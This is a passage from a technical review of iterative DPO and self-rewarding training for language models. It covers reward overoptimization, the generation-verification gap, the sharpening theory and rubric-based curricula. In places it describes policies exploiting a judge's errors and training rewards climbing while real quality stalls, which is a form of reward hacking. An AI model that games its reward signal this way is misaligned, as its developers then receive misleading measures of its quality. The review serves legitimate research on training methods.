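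They then ran 500 iterations with Llama-3.2-1B as the policy and a frozen copy of it supplying the preferences. The reward model was again limited, because only its final layer was trainable. A larger Qwen model compared the resulting policies on 817 TruthfulQA prompts.

| Comparison with ordinary iterative training | Corrected version wins | Ordinary version wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
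| Correction using successive reward models | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The first version had access to the true preferences when it chose answers, so its larger advantage is not surprising. Only the second could be used in practice, and its advantage is small (p = 0.03). The correction helps in these comparisons, but none of them includes the initial model, so they don't show that ordinary retraining made the policy worse. Gauthier and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

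The results of the two simulations are compatible. Wolf and colleagues found that retraining usually helped, but they ran only four rounds and got their best results by keeping all the old labels. Gauthier and colleagues' evidence for collapse comes from a long run with a weak reward model trained only on recent labels. Retraining is more likely to help than to harm if the reward model is large enough and is trained on labels for both old and new answers.

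### What applies to iterative DPO

Most iterative DPO recipes continue from the last policy, which was the worst choice in Wolf and colleagues' simulation. Xu and colleagues' early version is an exception, but it had only one preference round.

The simulation is a reason to test restarts in iterative DPO, but it doesn't show that the usual practice is wrong. PPO samples new answers throughout training, so a restarted policy still learns from its own answers. With DPO, a restarted policy would have to learn from pairs of answers that later policies generated. Tang and colleagues found that an SFT model barely improved when it trained on answers from a much better policy. Restarting could therefore solve one problem but make DPO training less effective.

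Rounds of iterative DPO are also usually short, often with fewer than 200 updates, while each PPO round in the simulation was long enough to cause severe overoptimization. Continuing from a policy that has hardly overoptimized is less risky because it has little to recover from. The published runs of two or three rounds may be too short for the problem to appear.

Model size is another difference, but the size of the policy may matter less than the size of the reward model. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance in both. Larger reward models were more robust in their experiments and in the later simulations. Reward models for iterative DPO often have several billion parameters, so a proxy with 70 million probably exaggerates the problem. The simulated labels understate the problem because they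 lack the disagreements and mistakes of human annotators.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) ran a larger but only partly comparable test in *Alignment Tampering*, using a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4.1 as the labeller. They pooled the labels and restarted the policy for five rounds. This did not suppress a bias built into the initial model until the fifth round, and it somewhat reduced answer quality.

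### Overoptimization within a single DPO run

DPO can overoptimize within one pass over its data, so a fall in quality after several rounds may not be due to the number of rounds. The clearest evidence is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which covers Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters trained on summarization data with DPO, IPO or SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

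With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL distance grew. When the constraint was loose, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately. IPO kept the policy closer to the reference, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues' formula fits these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in $d$ fits about as well as the formula. The data therefore confirm a peak and a decline but not the formula's logarithm, on which the predicted gain of $\beta d\log k$ depends. The study also covers only one round on a fixed dataset.

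Neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking the preference pairs was a good guide to the win rate, so a developer who watches only these numbers could easily miss the peak. The chosen answers also became less likely during training. The win rate rose at first as this happened, and fell only beyond a certain point. In Pang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, by contrast, keeping the correct solutions from becoming less likely brought a large improvement. The difference may lie in the task, since many summaries can be good but a mathematics problem has one correct answer.

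The paper attributes the decline to the DPO loss not determining how much probability the policy gives to answers outside the comparisons. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the reference model gives each the same probability. The data contains two comparisons between the first and second answers, and each answer is preferred once. The loss is then lowest whenever those two answers are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50% meets this condition, but so does one that gives each of them 1% and gives 98% to the third answer, which nobody has judged.

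In a small experiment with short artificial sequences, all three losses moved probability to sequences that were not in the data. Training on a fixed dataset does not correct such a shift. In iterative DPO, the next round would sample the third answer often, and the judge would rank it against others. Fresh sampling should therefore limit the damage, provided the judge is accurate on such answers.

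## Why further rounds stop helping: the gap between generating and verifying

A round of preference optimization can teach the policy only the distinctions that the judge can make. If a model writes both right and wrong answers to a question and can often tell which are which, it can learn from its own output. Once its answers are all equally good, or it can no longer tell which are better, it learns nothing from another round.

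Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave this idea a measure, the generation-verification gap. It is the rise in average accuracy when one keeps only the answers that a judge accepts:

$$\text{gap}=J(\text{accepted answers})-J(\text{all answers})$$

Here $J$ is the average accuracy. The judge filters the answers to each question separately, so it cannot raise $J$ by discarding the answers to hard questions. In self-improvement, the judge is the model that wrote the answers.

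### Why the gains shrink even with a constant judge

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and 60 are correct. The judge accepts 80% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 48 correct answers and 12 wrong ones. The accepted set is 80% correct, compared with 60% for the full set, so the gap is 20 points.

In general, if a share $p$ of the answers is correct and the judge accepts a share $a$ of the correct ones and $b$ of the wrong ones, then

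$$\text{gap}=\frac{p(1-p)(a-b)}{ap+b(1-p)}$$

The gap is zero if the answers are all correct or all wrong, or if the judge accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. It is negative if the judge accepts wrong answers more often.

Now suppose training closes the gap completely, so that the new model is as accurate as the accepted set, and the judge stays the same. Each round then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $a/b$, which is 8/3 here. Over four rounds, accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, 91.4%, 96.6% and 98.7%, with gains of 20, 11.4, 5.2 and 2.1 points. The gains shrink because fewer wrong answers remain for the judge to remove, so shrinking gains are not evidence that a judge has got worse.

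In real training, a round's gain need not equal the gap. Song and colleagues show that a round gains at least the gap minus an error term for how imperfectly the new model reproduces the filtered answers. A round can also gain more than the gap, for reasons unrelated to judging.

### Gaps in 21 base models

Song and colleagues measured the gap on GSM8K for 21 models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used base models, without post-training, to avoid its side effects. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once in one of several ways:

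- **Multiple choice:** the model labels the answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability of "Correct" is the score.
- **Written reasoning:** the model justifies its verdict briefly, then gives either a yes-or-no judgment or a score from 1 to 10.
- **Tournament:** the model compares answers in pairs, and the winners advance until one of 32 is left.

Every gap on GSM8K was below eight points, compared with 20 in the example. The team chose the acceptance thresholds that worked best, so the gaps may be slightly overstated. The table shows results for the Qwen-1.5 models with written scores, where answers were accepted if they scored at least 8. The relative gap divides each question's gap by the room left for improvement on that question.

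| Model size | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | −0.01 | −0.1% |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 0.95 | 3.1% |
| 4B | 50.2% | 2.14 | 6.9% |
| 7B | 53.2% | 1.84 | 5.5% |
| 14B | 63.9% | 1.69 | 8.0% |
| 32B | 70.3% | 1.84 | 8.4% |
| 72B | 74.6% | 2.47 | 15.0% |

The paper's main scaling claim is that the relative gap rises steadily with pre-training compute, at least with a suitable way of judging. The trend is clear despite a dip at 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't appear in the absolute gap.

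Part of the rise is arithmetic, because a fixed judge's relative gap, $p(a-b)/\big(ap+b(1-p)\big)$, grows with the model's accuracy. The judge in the example would have a relative gap of 35% for a model that is right 33% of the time and 56%, or 1.6 times as much, for one that is right 75% of the time. The measured relative gap rose almost fivefold between the 1.8B and 72B models, so the larger models probably do judge better. A separate test supports this, since larger judges produced larger gaps on the same answers. With a fixed judge, answers from larger models produced smaller gaps, presumably because their mistakes were harder to spot.

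Song and colleagues also conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, and name Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B as examples. Their results support this well only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Qwen-2 0.5B had a positive gap in seven of eight settings, and Llama-2 7B never had a negative gap. But both had gaps below one point when they judged with written reasoning, as self-rewarding models usually do.

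The scaling pattern may not hold for the models that preference training normally starts from. The relative gap did not rise steadily with size in two of the three families of chat or instruction-tuned models the team tested.

The size of the gap depends as much on the task as on the model. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, every gap was below one point and many were negative. A model that lacks a fact has little basis for recognizing a correct answer, which may help explain why self-rewarding did not improve Llama 2 70B's score on the same test. Checking a solution to a small sudoku puzzle should be much easier than finding one. Filtering raised Qwen-2 72B's score on these puzzles from 8.8% to 25.8%, but most models, including Llama-3 70B, gained nothing, apparently because they could not carry out the check.

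### Saturation after two or three rounds

For the repeated rounds, Song and colleagues used Qwen-1.5 models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each model answered the questions, judged each of its answers yes or no with written reasoning, and trained on the ones it accepted. They also tried a preference-based update, using the DPO loss with an added likelihood term that Pang and colleagues had used for mathematics.

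On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four model sizes. On the harder MATH problems, this took four rounds. With multiple-choice judging, the 7B model's gap nearly vanished after one round. Multiple-choice judging had sharply raised or lowered accuracy on many questions at once, while judging with written reasoning changed accuracy on most questions only a little.

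Measuring the gap separately from accuracy also revealed a gain unrelated to judgment. After the first round, the 7B and 14B models were more accurate than the filtered answers they had trained on, because they had learned to put answers in the format the test expects. In a study that reported only accuracy before and after training, this gain would look like self-improvement and would make the first round look better than the later ones.

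Saturation after two or three rounds was found in one model family on two mathematics datasets, and it is not a general limit. The number of rounds depends on how much training goes into each one. The listed settings, apparently for each round, are 2,000 updates with batches of 64, or 128,000 examples, which is far more than in many iterative DPO recipes. Meta-Rewarding was still improving on AlpacaEval in its fourth round, and J-Zero, which kept writing new tasks, was still improving in its tenth iteration. The finding that capacity made no difference applies only to the speed of saturation, so larger models can still finish at a higher accuracy.

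### How average accuracy rises while some questions are lost

Song and colleagues suggest that improvement stops because the answers lose "effective diversity". They measure this with pass@$k$, the share of questions for which at least one of $k$ answers is correct. Over successive rounds, pass@$k$ rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$, meaning the model was right more often on a single attempt but left more questions unsolved even after many attempts.

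A small change to the worked example reproduces this pattern. Suppose the model starts at 60% on every question, and the judge behaves as before on four-fifths of them. On the remaining fifth, it accepts 30% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones.

| Rounds | Accuracy on one attempt | Gain | At least one correct in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | – | 100% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 11.2 | 100% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 5.4 | 97% |
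| 3 | 78.7% | 2.1 | 91% |

Accuracy levels off at 80%. By then the model always answers the first group correctly and the second group wrongly, and the gap is zero on both. More rounds with this judge can't improve accuracy on the second group, because the model no longer writes correct answers to those questions.

The team tested this explanation by changing the judge of the 7B model. When they filtered its solutions against known answers, pass@$k$ did not fall for large $k$, but it did fall when the 72B model was the judge. Repetition alone therefore doesn't cause the loss, and using a stronger but imperfect judge doesn't prevent it. This is the best evidence in the paper on why self-improvement stops, although it comes from one model on one dataset.

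The result does not necessarily conflict with *Progress or Regress?*, in which solutions became less varied even though the models trained on answers checked against a key. Fifty copies of one correct solution give the same pass@$k$ as fifty different correct solutions, so a model's solutions can become less varied in wording or method while it still solves the same questions.

Combining judges can enlarge the gap. For Qwen-2 1.5B, multiple choice gave a gap of 5.3 points and written scores gave 2.8, while accepting only the answers that passed both gave 7.7. The two methods tended to make different mistakes, which makes their agreement informative. But a judge with a negative gap can still do harm when combined with a better one. For Qwen-1.5 14B, multiple choice alone had a gap of −6.1 points, and adding a yes-or-no judgment with a positive gap only raised it to −5.7.

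### A guarantee of confidence, not correctness

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* claims that repeated rounds overcome a poor starting model, whose influence decays exponentially. This conclusion appears much more hopeful than the other paper's, but the two papers study different quantities. The reward in this theorem is the model's own log-probability for an answer, which involves no checking.

The theorem bounds the share of prompts on which the final model is still unsure of its favorite answer. Let $F_T$ be the share of prompts on which the model, after $T$ rounds, gives its favorite answer a probability of at most $1-\delta$. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is

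$$F_T\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}}+s^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),\qquad s=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{cn}}}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $n$ is the number of answer pairs in each round, and $\delta$ sets how much doubt counts as a failure.
- $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the starting model is. It is the average, over prompts, of one divided by the probability of the model's favorite answer.
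- $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its favorite answer on any prompt in any round.
- $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favorite answer and the runner-up, again over all prompts and rounds.

The proof assumes that $c$ and $\gamma$ are positive, so there is always a clear favorite. It also assumes that the model class contains the exact solution of each round's objective and that $\beta$ is at most on the order of $1/\sqrt n$. The training loss is a regression on the difference between the two rewards, so unlike ordinary DPO it uses the size of the difference as well as its sign.

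The bound doesn't account for whether an answer is right or whether people would like it, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time counts as a success. The paper explains that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference, but still describes the outcome as better alignment and performance. That would follow only if the answers the model initially favored were good.

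This happens because the exact update raises every probability to the power $1+1/\beta$, which never changes the order of the answers. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time, the right one 35%, and another wrong one 25%. With $\beta=1$, the model becomes more confident in the first wrong answer, whose share rises to 46%, 58% and 73% over three rounds, while accuracy ends at 25%, down from 35%.

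The small $\beta$ that the theorem requires also makes the sharpening far more abrupt than in practice. For 10,000 pairs, $\beta$ would be about 0.01, ignoring constants. After one exact round, an answer that was 10% more likely than its rival would be about 15,000 times as likely as the rival, compared with less than three times at the common setting of 0.1.

Even the claim about the starting model is weaker than it looks. By definition, $c$ covers round 0 as well as the later rounds, so no starting probability of a favorite answer can be below $c$, and $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$. The second term in the brackets is then never larger than the first, so any number of extra rounds can at most halve the bound. If the starting model gives its favorite answer a low probability on even one prompt, $c$ is small, and that penalty does not decay with more rounds. The exponential decay would mean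 more if $c$ covered only the later rounds and one could show separately that it becomes large.

The bound is even weaker for long answers. If a model gives its most likely next token a probability of at most 0.9 at each of 200 steps, its most likely answer has a probability below one in a billion. With $c$ that small, the bound is uninformative at any realistic number of training pairs. It is more informative for short answers, or for a model that already puts high probability on one answer.

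The underlying idea is now called sharpening, after a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues. According to Song and colleagues, Huang's team used the probability of a whole answer as its score and proved that training on the filtered answers is optimal under certain conditions on the starting model. Huang's analysis covers a single round, and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* aims to extend it.

If training only sharpens the model, accuracy should plateau. Once the model reliably gives its most likely answer, there is nothing left to sharpen, and its accuracy equals the share of questions on which that answer was right. The results on mathematics partly fit this. Majority-vote accuracy levelled off after one round in Tu and colleagues' three-round run. It kept rising in Pang and colleagues' run, where training used known answers, which can change the model's most likely answer.

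The theory paper also points out that an exponential decay matches the early gains and later plateaus in self-rewarding experiments. The worked example with a constant judge matches them too, so we can't use the shape of the curve to choose between explanations that all predict shrinking gains.

### Three ways to lose the gap

Chat answers are not simply right or wrong, so Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, defined the gap with a quality score $Q$ between 0 and 1. Their version is the average gain in quality from sampling two answers and keeping the one that the judge prefers. It splits into two factors:

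$$\text{gap}=\mu\,\nu,\qquad \mu=\mathbb{E}\,|Q(y)-Q(y')|,\qquad \nu=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[|Q(y)-Q(y')|\,(q-\tfrac12)\big]}{\mu}$$

The first factor, $\mu$, is how much two answers to the same prompt differ in quality. The second, $\nu$, is how much better than chance the judge ranks them, with more weight on pairs that differ more. Here $q$ is the probability that the judge picks the better answer.

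In the original example, two random answers differ in correctness 48% of the time. If the judge picks at random whenever it accepts both or rejects both, it chooses the correct answer in 75% of these pairs, 25 points above chance. The gap is $0.48\times0.25=0.12$, so choosing between two answers raises accuracy from 60% to 72%. Motwani and colleagues prove that the improvement from a small, idealized training step is proportional to this gap.

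Progress can therefore stop because the answers no longer differ in quality, as when a model runs out of problems it solves only sometimes. It can also stop because the judge ranks answers no better than chance, which is a risk when the judge's scores drift toward the maximum. If the policy learns to exploit the judge's errors, $\nu$ turns negative and further training makes the answers worse.

### Judging one criterion at a time

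Motwani and colleagues tested ways to maintain the gap between generating and verifying in creative writing. They trained Qwen3-4B with online reinforcement learning, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. The judge compared stories in pairs on one criterion at a time, such as plot or dialogue. Every 100 training steps, they added a new criterion and gave it half the total weight, dividing the rest among the earlier ones. The run covered 13 criteria in 1,300 steps.

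The baseline scored each story against a fixed rubric. Its training reward climbed almost to the maximum, while its win rate on new stories levelled off within a few hundred steps. The paper also reports artifacts in models trained directly on self-verification, including stray non-English tokens in English stories. Repetition of word sequences rose from 11.5 for the starting model to 13.6 with the fixed rubric, but fell to 7.5 with the new method.

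In another test, the team trained on a single criterion for 200 steps. The model kept improving on that criterion, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. This small-scale overoptimization is why the team added a criterion every 100 steps.

The ablations separate the effects of the two changes, using GPT-5.2 as the benchmark judge. Story results are win rates against the starting model, and health advice results are score improvements on HealthBench.

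| Training method | Stories: win rate | Health advice: improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed rubric, pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | not reported |
| Criteria added over time, absolute scores | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Criteria added over time, pairwise comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

On stories, most of the improvement over the baseline came from comparing answers instead of scoring them. Adding criteria over time improved results by about four points when answers were compared, but did not help when they were given absolute scores. On health advice, where the criteria are easier to check, adding them over time accounted for most of the gain.

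Three professional annotators, who each compared 500 pairs of stories, preferred the trained model to the starting model 70.5% of the time. This is stronger human evidence than in most studies of self-improvement, but the annotators did not compare the new method with the baseline. The size of the gain depended on the benchmark judge. On a second writing benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the trained model in 59.2% of comparisons but gave it a slightly lower rubric score (40.0) than the starting model (40.8).

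The method uses no human labels, but people wrote the criteria, so some information comes from outside the model. The baseline also had a rubric, which suggests that the way the information reaches the policy matters too. Using a simplified model of the judge, Motwani and colleagues calculate that one overall verdict on $K$ equally weighted criteria carries about $1/K^2$ as much information about any one criterion as a direct comparison on that criterion. With 13 criteria, that is about 1/169 as much.

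### When the feedback runs out before the capability does

A single overall score can also hide what a model still has to learn. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) argues that some plateaus occur while the model could still improve, because the feedback no longer provides the information needed to choose the next training data. The benchmark that defines success stays fixed throughout, so the claim is not that the benchmark misses real progress.

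An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 examines the failures of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, creates or finds new data, fine-tunes the model and tests it again, so the setup is not self-rewarding. The agent declares a plateau when the smoothed gain stays below 0.1 points per 10,000 added examples for three iterations. It then breaks the score into more detailed measures, adds harder versions of the task, or adds related tasks, in that order.

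In one case, a detailed measure revealed why scores on two long-document benchmarks had stalled at 87.2 and 66.0. The agent found that 31% of answers ran too long and were cut off. The original training data included written reasoning but the added examples did not, and the mixture had apparently taught the model to start reasoning without finishing. After the agent rewrote the added examples in the original format, only 8% of answers ran too long, and the scores rose to 90.3 and 69.0. The model had not reached the limit of its ability, and more data in the faulty format would probably not have helped.

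Across eight benchmarks, each with its own training run, the average score was 73.7 with changing feedback and 66.4 with only the benchmark's total score. Both methods used similar amounts of data, and each score comes from the best checkpoint on the benchmark that guided the training. The harder and related tasks also added different training data, so better diagnosis accounts for only part of the difference. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* acknowledges that the approach doesn't help when a task has no harder version, no close relative and no useful breakdown of its score.
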